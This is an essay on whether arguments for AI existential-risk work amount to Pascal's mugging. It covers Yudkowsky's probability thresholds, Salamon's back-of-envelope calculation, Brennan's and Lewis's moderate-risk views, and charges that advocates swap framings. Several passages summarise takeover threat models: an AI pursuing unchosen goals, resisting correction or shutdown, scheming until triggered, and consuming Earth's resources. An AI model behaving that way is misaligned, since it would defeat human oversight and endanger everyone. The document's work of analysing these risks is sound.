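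Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's mistake was the ten per cent estimate, not a failure to multiply a small probability by a large harm. In his view, no known physics made a chain reaction improbable, so Fermi should have given a higher number. He suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had expected Rabi's reply, and one in ten thousand if he had expected an answer to that. Expected-value arithmetic can't persuade someone who can keep lowering the probability.

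Yudkowsky describes two ways in which people underestimate probabilities. The first is to multiply together the probabilities of all the steps that must go right for something to happen, without also listing the different ways it could come about. The second is to put a claim into an unpromising category, such as "people who think the fate of the world depends on them", and judge it by the category's record. Someone who underestimates a probability and then multiplies it by a huge payoff may end up doing the right thing, because the two errors offset each other. Yudkowsky worries about people who follow his advice not to act on tiny probabilities but keep the habits that make real dangers look unlikely.

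Several readers defended Fermi. One quoted another passage in which Rhodes explains that nobody yet knew whether splitting uranium released the neutrons that a chain reaction needs, and that only an experiment could settle it. Given that uncertainty, and the fact that natural uranium did not explode by itself, ten per cent may have been a fair guess. Another reader mentioned nuclear fusion, where the pessimists about commercial power have been right for decades. Yudkowsky's story shows that a great physicist can be too sceptical, but one case chosen after the fact doesn't show how often that happens.

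Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim" multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when it comes to existential risk. His main reason is that several technologies could decide humanity's future, so if one project has only a tiny chance of helping, there should be another with a better chance. In a separate discussion, he added that people who say the probability doesn't matter have excused themselves from giving evidence, and their conclusion no longer depends on what the world is like.

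He still agrees with Bostrom about the stakes. In the comment that begins in capitals, he calls seven billion lives a "stupidly low number", because future galaxies are worth so much more than everyone now alive. But he rejects Bostrom's use of expected value to decide what to do however small the probabilities become.

### Where he draws the line

Yudkowsky has named several probabilities below which he loses interest, and the figure depends on the kind of decision.

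| Probability | What Yudkowsky says about it |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Much too high to leave out of a major strategic decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it |
| 7 per cent | A reasonable basis for action when the payoff is large |
| 0.1 per cent | Usually fine to ignore if the risk arises only once |
| 1 in 2,000 | Too low to justify a long-term project, though he sometimes avoids dangers that small |
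| 1 in 10,000 | Anyone who plans their life around such a chance of a huge payoff is "almost certainly doomed in practice" |

A reader joked that the person in the last row would be doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. The criticism is fair, because saying that you will almost certainly fail only restates the odds. An expected-value reasoner already knows the odds and thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt. Yudkowsky's cut-offs are rules of thumb for someone who expects to find better options, and they don't refute fanaticism. He says that if no existential-risk project has a better chance than 1 in 2,000, you ought to start one that does.

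The 7 per cent comes from a recorded talk about the case for his institute's work. The speaker estimated an 80 per cent chance that people eventually build advanced AI, an 80 per cent chance that it kills us if nobody takes precautions, a 40 per cent chance that we manage to take them, and a 30 per cent chance that current work is the reason we do. The product is between 7 and 8 per cent. Yudkowsky thought some of the numbers looked suspiciously moderate, but he said that sane people act on a 7 per cent chance of a large payoff when they start internet companies.

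His opponent attacked the 30 per cent. To use that number, a donor would have to be 30 per cent sure that humanity survives with this organisation and dies without it, and hardly anyone is that sure about any organisation. The answer depends heavily on this input. The other three multiply to about 26 per cent, so if the fourth were below about 1 in 500, the total would drop under 1 in 2,000 and Yudkowsky's own rule would tell him to find another project. (He applies the rule to whole projects and not to single donations, which can only ever shift the odds very slightly.)

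The same goes for anyone who starts from a lower estimate of the danger. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100 is right, a project would have to remove about an eighth of the risk to reach 1 in 2,000. Yudkowsky can be strict about small probabilities because he thinks the danger is so large.

### The case that doom is likely

People who reject Pascal's reasoning still disagree widely about how large the risk is. Some make the likely-doom claim, that catastrophe is more likely than not unless the world changes course. In a 2025 profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5 per cent. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky announced in a 2022 April Fool's Day post that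 his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The premise, which he may have meant seriously, was that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

Irving's even odds put him at the very edge of this group, while Yudkowsky's figure leaves humanity about 1 chance in 200.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They answer the charge that they are making a Pascal's wager by saying that the probability is high. On the book's website, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Soares also told Hagens (2025) in an interview that even the optimists, who are the people building AI, put the chance that it kills us all at around 10 per cent.

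Their argument goes roughly like this. Companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can say in advance what goals a more powerful system will have. Progress is unlikely to stop at the level of the best human scientists. *The Problem* (2025), their institute's introduction to the subject, argues that engineers can scale up an AI more easily than evolution could widen the human birth canal, which limits the size of our heads. The resulting system could outmanoeuvre all of humanity in pursuit of goals that nobody chose. Most possible goals would be very bad for us, because most of the worlds an AI might try to bring about have no room for human life, so our ignorance of the details doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. An AI with almost any goal will also do better if people can't correct or stop it, so safeguards have to work against its other abilities.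 The institute's own workshops on how to build an AI that accepts correction didn't produce a good idea. In the end the AI uses up the Earth's resources for its own purposes, and everyone dies as a side effect.

### Whether the title claims too much

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no "probably" in it. When Mounk, a political scientist who hosts the podcast The Good Fight, asked co-author Nate Soares what it meant, Soares said that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, "the most likely outcome" is that literally everyone dies, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. The book's website also says the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting to a friend who is about to drink poison that they will die. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would think the warning dishonest for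 leaving that out.

Some people who worry about AI objected to the book's title. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), a long defence of the book on LessWrong, sorts their complaints into three. The first is that the authors exaggerated, which Raemon thinks is plainly false because both men have said for years that they believe what the title states. The second is that obvious errors in reasoning made them wildly overconfident, and that they would damage everyone else's credibility. Raemon doesn't think these are errors, let alone obvious ones. The third is that the most extreme and simplified view would get all the attention when a similar, more careful thesis was available. Raemon has the most sympathy for this complaint, and accepts that the book and its title might turn out to be a mistake if the optimists are right about some things.

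Much of Raemon's defence depends on the conditions attached to the book's claim, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding anything like today's. Raemon argues that you don't disagree with this thesis if you expect researchers to learn how to predict what training will produce, or expect the leading company to stop in time, because you then expect its conditions not to hold.

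This is correct, but it makes the title a conditional claim, like Soares's "yes" on Clearer Thinking, rather than a forecast. The conditions are also a little vague. Raemon concedes that the authors are unclear about what counts as current techniques, and the more loosely you read that phrase, the harder it is to say what would prove them wrong.

Raemon lists several serious disagreements that remain, two of which bear on the title. The first is that an AI might care about people very slightly and keep us alive because doing so would take few of its resources. Raemon thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that this would make the outcome anything other than extremely bad, because leaving the Earth alone would delay the AI's expansion and lose it many galaxies' worth of resources. The second is that there may be no sharp line between AI that can defeat humanity and AI that can't. If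 people can keep making a takeover harder, the title's "it" may be the wrong way to think about the danger. Raemon finds this argument interesting but disagrees with some of its assumptions.

Other readers disagreed about the lack of a "probably" in the title. One reviewer said he would add the word before "dies" and otherwise agreed. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog joked about writing a rebuttal with a title that began "If Anyone Builds It, Low Odds Anyone Dies". Harms, an alignment researcher at the authors' institute, answered that the book argues for its claim without requiring readers to be more than 90 per cent sure of it. In another exchange on LessWrong, someone asked why the book had that title if the point was not to convince people that it was true.

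Such a claim also affects the people who believe it. A critic who favours caution about AI wrote that many smart and caring people had put their lives on hold, or made what the critic considered bad decisions, because they expected superintelligence to kill them. The critic thought that overstating doom to bring about a slowdown does real harm. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't being dishonest if they believe what they write, but the effect on their readers is a good reason to care whether the risk is 60 or 99 per cent, even if both would justify the same policy.

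The comparison with poison works for Yudkowsky and Soares because they think death is overwhelmingly likely. Someone who put the odds at 1 in 10 and gave the same warning would be exaggerating.

### The case for a moderate risk

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts an estimate of about 10 per cent for the risk and rejects arguments modelled on Pascal's wager. Hubinger's estimate is similar, at over 10 per cent within a decade. People who hold this moderate-risk view need a slightly different defence from Yudkowsky's, because they want others to act against a catastrophe that they think probably won't happen.

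The usual defence, which Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* outlines, distinguishes small but ordinary probabilities from minute ones. It holds that expected-value reasoning works well at 1 per cent, and that the risk from AI is closer to 1 per cent than to the odds in Pascal's mugging.

Ozy Brennan (2026), in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, makes this case from the lowest estimate in the group. For a magazine article, Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade. They said 10 per cent, 20, 50, and sometimes 99. Nobody said 1 in a sextillion and argued that the work was still worthwhile because of all the people who might live in the future.

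Brennan compares a 10 per cent chance to a library that gives away ice cream one day a week, when you can't remember which day. If you suggest dropping in to check, nobody accuses you of being misled by an infinitesimal chance of infinite ice cream. (The chance there is 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent.)

Brennan doesn't accept the safety workers' figures, partly because of who gives them. Brennan argues that people who look into the evidence and conclude that extinction is close take jobs trying to prevent it, while those who conclude that AI will only automate software engineering work on other things. People whose colleagues put the risk at 99 per cent will also feel restrained when they put it at 50. Brennan adds that AI has done best at software, which its makers know best, and expects them to find the physical world much harder. When pressed for a number, Brennan puts the risk at maybe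 1 per cent.

Because of the same selection effect, Brennan's informal survey is weak evidence of how high the risk is, but it does show that these workers aren't relying on minute probabilities.

Brennan thinks 1 per cent is an ordinary probability as well, about the chance that someone has coeliac disease. But a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone is far from normal for a new technology. People developing malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would find it absurd to be asked whether their work might do that. AI developers say theirs might, and Brennan takes them seriously enough to be worried.

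This argument relies more on the developers' testimony than on any calculation. It would be weaker if they had some other reason to talk about extinction, and someone who doubts their judgement could reasonably put the risk below 1 per cent. But that estimate would have to be many factors of ten lower to be comparable to the odds in Pascal's mugging.

Brennan criticises the tiny-odds argument as harshly as Szabo did. Brennan argues that people can reason about chances of 1 in 100 and, with practice, 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a sextillion they have to consider possibilities that nobody can rank. For example, the main effect of your life might be to make a stranger late home from work, so that he and his wife conceive a different child, who becomes the wisest person who ever lived. Brennan also mentions the optimiser's curse. When you compare several actions using uncertain estimates and pick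 the one that looks best, you tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, and the error tends to be larger when the estimates are more speculative.

Brennan has equal scorn for people who notice that this argument is bad and use it to dismiss all work on existential risk.

### Acting on one in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk and is the source of the voting example, thinks a risk can be much smaller than 1 per cent without being Pascalian. He had heard people say that because they put some risk at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, they must be falling for Pascal's wager by working on it. Lewis thinks they confuse a risk that is less valuable to work on with one they can ignore on principle. If a risk is a hundred times smaller than you thought, working on it is a hundred times less valuable, other things being equal, but it may still be worth considering. He puts the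 boundary at one in a million, which he considers very conservative, because people routinely guard against risks above that level and call it prudence.

| Risk | Lewis's rough probability | What people do about it |
|---|---|---|
| An engine fails on a given airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Fit more than one engine and train pilots to land without one |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given flight | Under 1 in a million | Plan before each take-off for a failure |
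| Serious injury from crossing a road once without looking | About 8 in a million | Look both ways |
| A planet-killing asteroid hits in a given century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | Track asteroids and test ways to deflect them |

A pilot who skips pre-flight planning will almost certainly land safely, but we still admire pilots who plan before every flight, and nobody thinks they have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

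Lewis admits that his threshold, like any other, gives different answers depending on how you divide up a risk. Crossing a road once without looking carries a trivial eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury, but doing it every day for 70 years would raise the chance to nearly 1 in 5. He therefore suggests that a risk deserves ordinary treatment if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

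More seriously, airlines know these numbers from millions of flights, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. One commenter on Lewis's post, who shares Szabo's distrust of poor evidence, proposed treating even a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction in the ordinary way if careful astronomy supports it, but not if somebody more or less made the number up.

Lewis replied that he shared the intuition but would rather account for the doubt by lowering the probability estimate. If talk of AI catastrophe strikes you as outlandish, you can cut the estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then act on what is left. Cutting Häggström's 10 per cent by a factor of 1,000 leaves 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times Lewis's threshold of one in a million. You would have to cut it by a factor of 100,000 to reach that threshold.

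Lewis and Yudkowsky both reject Pascal's mugging, but they disagree about risks that are small but much larger than the mugger's. Yudkowsky says he can usually ignore a one-off risk of 1 in 1,000, while Lewis wants people to take a risk of 1 in a million seriously. They disagree partly because Lewis's examples are mostly precautions that take little effort each time, while Yudkowsky was mostly talking about how to spend a career. But people also spend whole careers on asteroid defence, and by Lewis's figures the danger from asteroids is far below any of Yudkowsky's cut-offs.

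## The charge that advocates swap the two framings

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Lewis want people to reduce the same danger, but they disagree about how small a chance is still worth acting on. Someone who argues with several such people may hear a different reason for acting after each objection. Some critics think individual advocates also switch reasons. They say the same advocate will tell people who doubt that catastrophe is likely that even a tiny chance would be enough, then tell people who object to Pascal's reasoning that catastrophe is likely.

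The evidence needed to support the charge depends on whether critics think a person or a movement has switched. A person might retreat from a high estimate mid-argument, or defend a modest claim when challenged and return to a bold one afterwards. A movement might also replace one argument with another without anyone in it changing their mind, which is harder to call dishonest.

### The 30 per cent in a recorded talk

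In 2013 a critic on LessWrong accused defenders of Yudkowsky's institute of retreating in this way. They were arguing about a recorded talk, apparently the one Anna Salamon gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis reported on the event and gave the talk's subtitle as "A back-of-the-envelope calculation". This is the calculation behind Yudkowsky's 7 per cent, and its last factor is the chance that current work is the reason humanity manages to take precautions:

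0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768

The critic said that LessWrong's discussion of the talk had gone from this "un-defensible 30%" to the view that the figure didn't matter.

Before watching the recording of the talk, Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument if the probability in it was no higher than 1 in 2,000. He watched it, found no such figure, and replied that an argument from a 7 per cent probability is not a Pascal's wager on its face. In an edit, the critic conceded that the 1 in 2,000 came from people discussing the talk, not from the talk.

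That concession weakens the charge a lot. Salamon gave the high number and other people used the low one, so the critic hadn't shown that anyone abandoned the first for the second. Yudkowsky said that in a real case, someone would have to give a tiny probability to the whole route by which humanity survives, and then use the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the next bit of effort should go there. He also disliked the milder habit of arguing that AI safety is very probably important and then, to sound modest, giving one's own organisation only a tiny chance of mattering.

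At least one person who heard the talk responded by arguing about the inputs. In *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong user gave a 20 per cent chance to a world in which intelligence is one clean quantity that can grow quickly, and 60 per cent to a world in which it is messy and grows slowly. The chance that current work saves us came out at roughly 2 per cent in both cases. Every life on Earth was at stake in each world, so the writer could leave the number of lives out of the comparison. The writer worried that work suited to the first world might do harm in the second.

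Yudkowsky faced a broader version of the charge in another LessWrong thread, where Karnofsky wrote that many readers thought arguments of the Pascal's mugging type were enough to show that a charity was outstanding. Karnofsky had mentioned only readers in general, and Yudkowsky asked, "Who?" Other critics who make the accusation likewise remember hearing the argument but seldom say from whom.

### Meeting a second argument after answering the first

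The December 2015 post by Wiblin against the "Pascal's mugging" label gave an example of what someone who does AI safety research might believe.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| People create a superintelligence within 100 years | 10 per cent |
| The safety problem is solvable if people work on it harder and earlier | 30 per cent |
| A team of five, working for their whole careers, adds a hundredth of that 30 per cent | 0.3 percentage points |
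| The team makes the difference (10 per cent × 0.3 points) | 0.03 per cent |
| Each member's share | 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000 |

This calculation doesn't include an enormous payoff. Wiblin said it would be completely reasonable to call the numbers over-optimistic, or to question whether work done now will help or harm. He wanted critics to make those arguments instead of naming a fallacy.

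One reader answered that "Pascal's mugging" was still the right response to arguments like Bostrom's, which made up most of the arguments for existential-risk work the reader had heard. Later the reader added that any group can present its main argument, hear a narrow objection, and reply that the objection doesn't apply to its other arguments. The reader understood why this frustrated people who had never put much weight on the main argument, but thought it made for a poor exchange.

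Advocates can reasonably have several arguments for the same work. A town engineer might say that a flood wall will save lives and also lower insurance premiums. If someone shows that premiums won't fall, the engineer can still appeal to the lives, but should stop mentioning premiums. The reader's complaint is fair to the extent that advocates kept using an argument after others had conceded its weakness, and something like that did happen. The defender who granted that Bostrom had written up the astronomical argument said it was neither the main reason nor the best one for doing the work. Someone else thought it was in one sense the strongest argument, because so much would follow if it were right, and that this was why people kept bringing it up. Another participant called it a "fallback position" for defending the work to someone who thinks it almost certainly won't succeed, and advised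 advocates not to use it. That comment is the closest anyone in the thread came to admitting that advocates swap arguments, although it came from someone who disapproved.

People at the time also disagreed about how common the argument was. In August 2015 Alexander wrote in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that the AI risk movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often". Four months later Wiblin's reader said it was most of what they heard. Neither had counted, and both could be right about the people they knew.

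Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, asked whether Matthews realised that MIRI had disowned such reasoning years earlier. The fellow attendee who backed up Matthews's account replied that Matthews had never said otherwise and was reporting what people at the conference told him. Carey's defence answers the charge against MIRI, but not against the people Matthews met. Another reply under Carey's post suggested that if the argument annoyed even people who had chosen to attend that conference, advocates should probably stop using it.

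### "Even just a 1% chance"

Thorstad (2025) makes a more careful version of the retreat charge in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. It concerns what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay low. The largest estimates of the future's value depend on this claim. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. He says some defenders don't contest either point, but reply that the hypothesis deserves at least a modest probability and that this is enough. He calls this reply the nontrivial probability gambit.

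One of his examples is the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who wrote that "even just a 1% chance" of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The other is *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* by Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a response to Thorstad's earlier paper. It assigns Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. That leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people, so cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ still creates 10²⁸ expected lives.

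Thorstad makes two main objections. The first is that anyone can name a hypothesis with enormous consequences. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and he doesn't think a rival hypothesis gets 1 per cent just because its supporters say so. The second objection is that the hypothesis advocates need requires three things to be true together. Risk must be very high today, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then stay low for a million or a billion years.

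He also argues that the move weakens the case for action when advocates repeat it. They make it about the size of the future population, whether fanaticism is correct, and how much we owe to people who don't exist yet. On the figures in Bentham's Bulldog's reply, if each disputed claim has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of being true, each one divides the expected number of lives by 10,000. That number is 10²⁸ after the first claim and still enormous after the second, but it falls to one after the eighth.

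Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works, for readers whose own estimates were near it. He added that Thorstad's published paper had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive", and that a hypothesis can easily have a probability above 1 per cent when the case for it is inconclusive. Another commenter thought the real dispute was over whether the hypothesis deserves a very low probability, and would side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" meant below about 1 in 10,000.

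Yetter-Chappell is right that an unproven claim can still have a non-negligible probability, and Thorstad is right that 1 per cent is also an estimate that needs reasons. But neither example shows an advocate swapping the two framings. Yetter-Chappell argued that a low probability was enough, without having first claimed that the time of perils was probable. The dispute is about whether the probability is as high as he needs.

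### Possible danger and probable doom

A different accusation is that advocates use the motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. A sceptic made this accusation in a LessWrong discussion about nineteenth-century fears of machines. The sceptic accepted the modest claim, that advanced AI could be dangerous, but said that it needs little evidence and that people could say the same of meeting aliens or cloning humans on a large scale. The bold claim, that doom is likely, needs much stronger evidence.

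The sceptic added that many people who hold the bold claim cite technical arguments for it, such as those about whether training will produce AI systems that scheme against their makers. If their belief doesn't depend on those arguments, refuting the arguments won't change their minds. Someone replied that this asked for the wrong kind of evidence. If a neighbour warns you of a flood, you want to know how sure they are of the direction it is coming from and how the land lies, and you don't much care whether they have studied hydrodynamics.

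The two claims are worth distinguishing, but that doesn't show that any particular person switches between them. The best-known defenders of the bold claim are poor examples of this. Even when Soares gives his book's title a softer reading, that death is "the most likely outcome", he is still making the bold claim.

Writers who try to speak for many advocates are easier to accuse of swapping the two framings. A community FAQ, *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, answers that disaster is "quite plausible, and maybe even probable". Someone with a p(doom) of 3 per cent could accept "quite plausible", and someone at 90 per cent could accept both descriptions, so a reader can't tell which position to refute. A note in the FAQ concedes that if there were a good reason to think catastrophe extremely improbable, a Pascalian argument might be the only way left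 to justify caring.

Isaac King recommends a similar but deliberate vagueness. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), he advises advocates to give precise definitions to people who understand probability and to tell everyone else simply that AI is risky and that we are gambling with our lives. He thinks explicit probabilities sound so strange to most people that they reject the whole message. He may well be right, and his advice doesn't require anyone to say anything false. But a listener who hears only that AI is "risky" will probably imagine a smaller danger than a speaker with a p(doom) of 90 per cent has in mind.

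Critics also struggle to find one position to attack. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their opponents have "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites them. Their essay first appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company whose own critics, they say, accuse its work of threatening the world. If advocates disagree among themselves, a critic who refutes Yudkowsky will next meet an advocate who never agreed with him, and this can feel like a retreat even though the second advocate hasn't changed position.

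From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* handles this better by separating the groups. The writer contrasts Yudkowsky's specific stories with the worry of a "low percent x-risk" community, whose members doubt every individual story but still think the total risk must be at least 1 to 5 per cent. The writer objects that some probabilities are close to zero, such as the chance that 40 tossed coins all land heads.

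A reader who identified with the low-percentage group answered that they had reached their figure by adding up the small chances they gave to an AI learning the wrong goal, someone deliberately building a destructive system, and a model scheming until something triggers it. The reader wondered whether they had good reasons for each of those chances or just disliked writing down zero. That is the right doubt to have about a low estimate, but it concerns the evidence and is unrelated to switching arguments.

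Sceptics can make the same move in reverse. The LessWrong post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* accuses some of them of doing so. A sceptic might say that existential risk from AI is low and then, when a critic mentions permanent disempowerment, defend only the narrower claim that AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

### Rising estimates across a movement

The broadest version of the charge appeared in the comments under King's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter wrote that many people had dismissed longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a key priority, as "mathematical blackmail", because even minute probabilities could justify unlimited spending. The commenter thought the biggest change since then was that advocates now stressed that the probability was not minute. Another comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* was blunter, saying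 that estimates of p(doom) "tended to rise" after people widely dismissed arguments about 10³⁵ future humans.

The second comment concedes that there are other explanations. Language models had surprised researchers, who could reasonably raise their estimates, and some people had expected doom all along. But it adds that sceptics may also use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to raise their estimate of the chance that the whole thing is blackmail.

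Sceptics may suspect that advocates choose whatever number persuades people, but the rise in estimates gives them little reason to. Suppose a sceptic is 20 per cent confident that advocates do this, and that such advocates had a 0.9 chance of raising their estimates, while honest advocates, watching language models improve, had a 0.8 chance. The sceptic's confidence should then rise only to about 22 per cent, because both kinds of advocate would probably have raised their estimates.

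The result depends on whether progress in AI ought to have alarmed an honest person. The commenter notes that it could have been reassuring, because companies were getting valuable work out of systems that only transform text and so had less reason to build machines that act on their own. If honest advocates had only a 0.5 chance of raising their estimates, the sceptic should put the probability of dishonesty at about 31 per cent, which is a bigger change but still leaves honesty more likely.

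Estimates can also rise without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI itself. Several people in these discussions split p(doom) into the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most tasks, arrives by some date, and the probability of doom if it does. Someone might always have given doom a 30 per cent chance if AGI arrives, and have thought in 2015 that AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Their p(doom) for 2050 would then have been 3 per cent. If progress persuades them that the chance of AGI by 2050 is 70 per cent, their p(doom) rises to 21 per cent. A participant in the LessWrong discussion about nineteenth-century fears gave much the same explanation for recent rises. People can reason about the danger from first principles, and can use benchmark scores, which measure what AI systems can do, to estimate how soon AGI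 will arrive.

This explanation applies only to rises in the first factor. If someone's estimate of doom given AGI also jumped soon after critics attacked the tiny-odds argument, and they could point to no new reason, the sceptic would have better evidence. The comment includes no such case. It also gives no dates for the dismissal or the rise in estimates, so it doesn't even show that one came soon after the other.

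### What people said between 2007 and 2026

Dated statements by named people are a better test than anyone's impression of a movement.

| Date | Who | How likely they thought it | What they did with tiny odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky | No estimate | Named the mugging, left it unsolved and said he wouldn't pay |
| 2009 | Salamon | Figures that imply about 38 per cent, even with safety work | Argued from 7.7 per cent instead |
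| 2013 | Bostrom | Reported typical estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for all existential risks this century | Calculated the value of cutting risk by as little as 10⁻²⁰ |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky | Above 80 per cent if nobody takes precautions | Disowned the argument |
| August 2015 | People at Effective Altruism Global | No estimate reported | Used the argument, according to Matthews and a fellow attendee |
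| December 2015 | Wiblin | 10 per cent for superintelligence within 100 years, as an example | Said most people in the field didn't rely on them |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | "Overwhelmingly more likely" than not | Said their case was not a Pascal's wager |
| 2025 | Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6 per cent | Accepted the argument |
| 2026 | Brennan | About 1 per cent | Called people who use it "very silly" |

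Salamon's 38 per cent comes from multiplying the talk's first two figures by the 60 per cent chance that we fail to take precautions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6). Yudkowsky's 2013 figure is based on his reaction to the same talk. He thought that a 20 per cent chance of surviving an AI without safeguards sounded like "quite an amazing bonanza", so he clearly put the chance of death in that case above 80 per cent.

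This record counts against the simple explanation that advocates turned to high estimates because critics had discredited the tiny-odds argument. Yudkowsky had been criticising Pascalian reasoning since 2007 and had high estimates by 2013. He opened *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* by saying that he had rejected the wager in all its forms for as long as he could remember. Salamon's figures are six years older than Matthews's article.

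Bostrom comes closest to using both framings in one place, since his 2013 paper discusses both large estimates of the risk and minute reductions in it. But he could use both consistently, because a risk can be large even if someone can lower it only slightly.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts both framings. Replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent and called the situation dire. Replying to Thorstad, the blogger relied on a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰. Someone who read only the first piece would get a very different idea of the case from someone who read only the second. But this does not appear to be a retreat from one framing to the other, because the blogger openly thinks that fanatical considerations should dominate when we are uncertain, and defended that view in another post a few days after replying to Thorstad.

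Matthews is the only person in the story who clearly changed his mind, and he became more concerned because of AI progress, not because an argument had failed.

The record is also incomplete in a way that favours advocates, because it consists of public statements by people who write a lot and know they will be quoted. The 2015 attendees are anonymous, and some of them may now say that doom is likely without mentioning what they used to say. So the simple charge fails against the best-known advocates, but nobody can test it against the attendees who prompted it.

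A weaker charge still stands, that the movement as a whole changed its emphasis. Suppose 40 of 100 advocates argue from tiny odds and 60 from high probabilities, and the 40 go quiet after critics mock their argument. Someone who listens to ten advocates a year would hear the tiny-odds argument from about four of them before the criticism and from none afterwards, although nobody has changed their mind. The commenter may have noticed something like this, though critics usually want advocates to drop a bad argument.

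### When a fallback argument is fair

Lawyers often argue in the alternative, for example by saying that a client never signed a contract and that, if he did, it had already expired. This is considered fair because either point is enough to win and the lawyer states both openly. An advocate can do the same by saying, "I think the risk is 30 per cent, but even at your 1 per cent we should do this." Three conditions must be met for this to differ from the swap that critics describe.

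The charge of swapping framings applies only if the same person makes both arguments. If Salamon says 30 per cent and someone else on the internet says the number doesn't matter, neither has retreated. Nor should Soares have to answer for the podcast host's remark about "even a chance". Likewise, an advocate who argues from tiny odds can't escape criticism by pointing out that Yudkowsky rejects that argument.

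Both probabilities must also be of the same event over the same time span. Someone who first says that everyone will probably die, and under questioning defends a 65 per cent total that consists mostly of permanent disempowerment, has kept the high probability but changed the event.

Finally, the lower probability has to support the same action. A 1 per cent chance of extinction may justify a good deal, but not necessarily whatever the speaker proposed at 90 per cent. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a common failure to meet this condition. Critics who call strong longtermism a Pascal's wager are usually attacking the claim that tiny reductions in existential risk outrank almost everything else. Brennan's reply that extinction has a substantial probability shows that people should care about AI, but not that AI outranks everything else, because that ranking depends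 on the small chance that the future will contain septillions of people. The commenter adds that a high risk of extinction makes so large a future even less likely. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* avoids this problem by comparing AI with airline safety, which people take seriously without ranking it above everything. P(doom) also doesn't settle what one person should do, because, as a commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* remarks, that depends on the person's chance of influencing the outcome.

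The charge is much easier to check when an argument states its probability threshold. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* counts a danger as credible if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. It calls only for urgent investigation and precautionary measures, and leaves their exact form for later discussion. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 can see immediately which premise they reject.

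### Two conversations with an official

Suppose an advocate tells an official that AI has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2040, and asks for a law requiring independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems. The official thinks the chance is closer to 1 per cent.

The advocate says that she stands by her figure and explains why, but agrees to use his. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. If the law removed a tenth of the risk at a cost of $100 billion, it would save eight million expected lives for $12,500 each. The official asks whether any number would make her give up. She answers that if his department values a life at $10 million, the law stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below about 1 in 80,000, and she would then withdraw the proposal.

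This is a sound argument in the alternative. The advocate has considered only extinction by 2040 and one law, and she has not counted future generations. The official can still dispute her claim that the law would remove a tenth of the risk, and if he is right, her argument fails.

Suppose a different advocate tells the official that AI will almost certainly kill everyone by 2040 and that governments must ban all further AI research. The official finds a gap in the reasoning. The advocate replies that the gap doesn't matter, because with 10⁵² future lives at stake even a one-in-a-trillion chance would justify the ban. The official asks what probability would be too low, and the advocate says none would be. Tired of arguing, the official grants that AI might cause some serious accidents. The next morning the advocate tells a journalist that even the government accepts that AI will probably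 destroy us.

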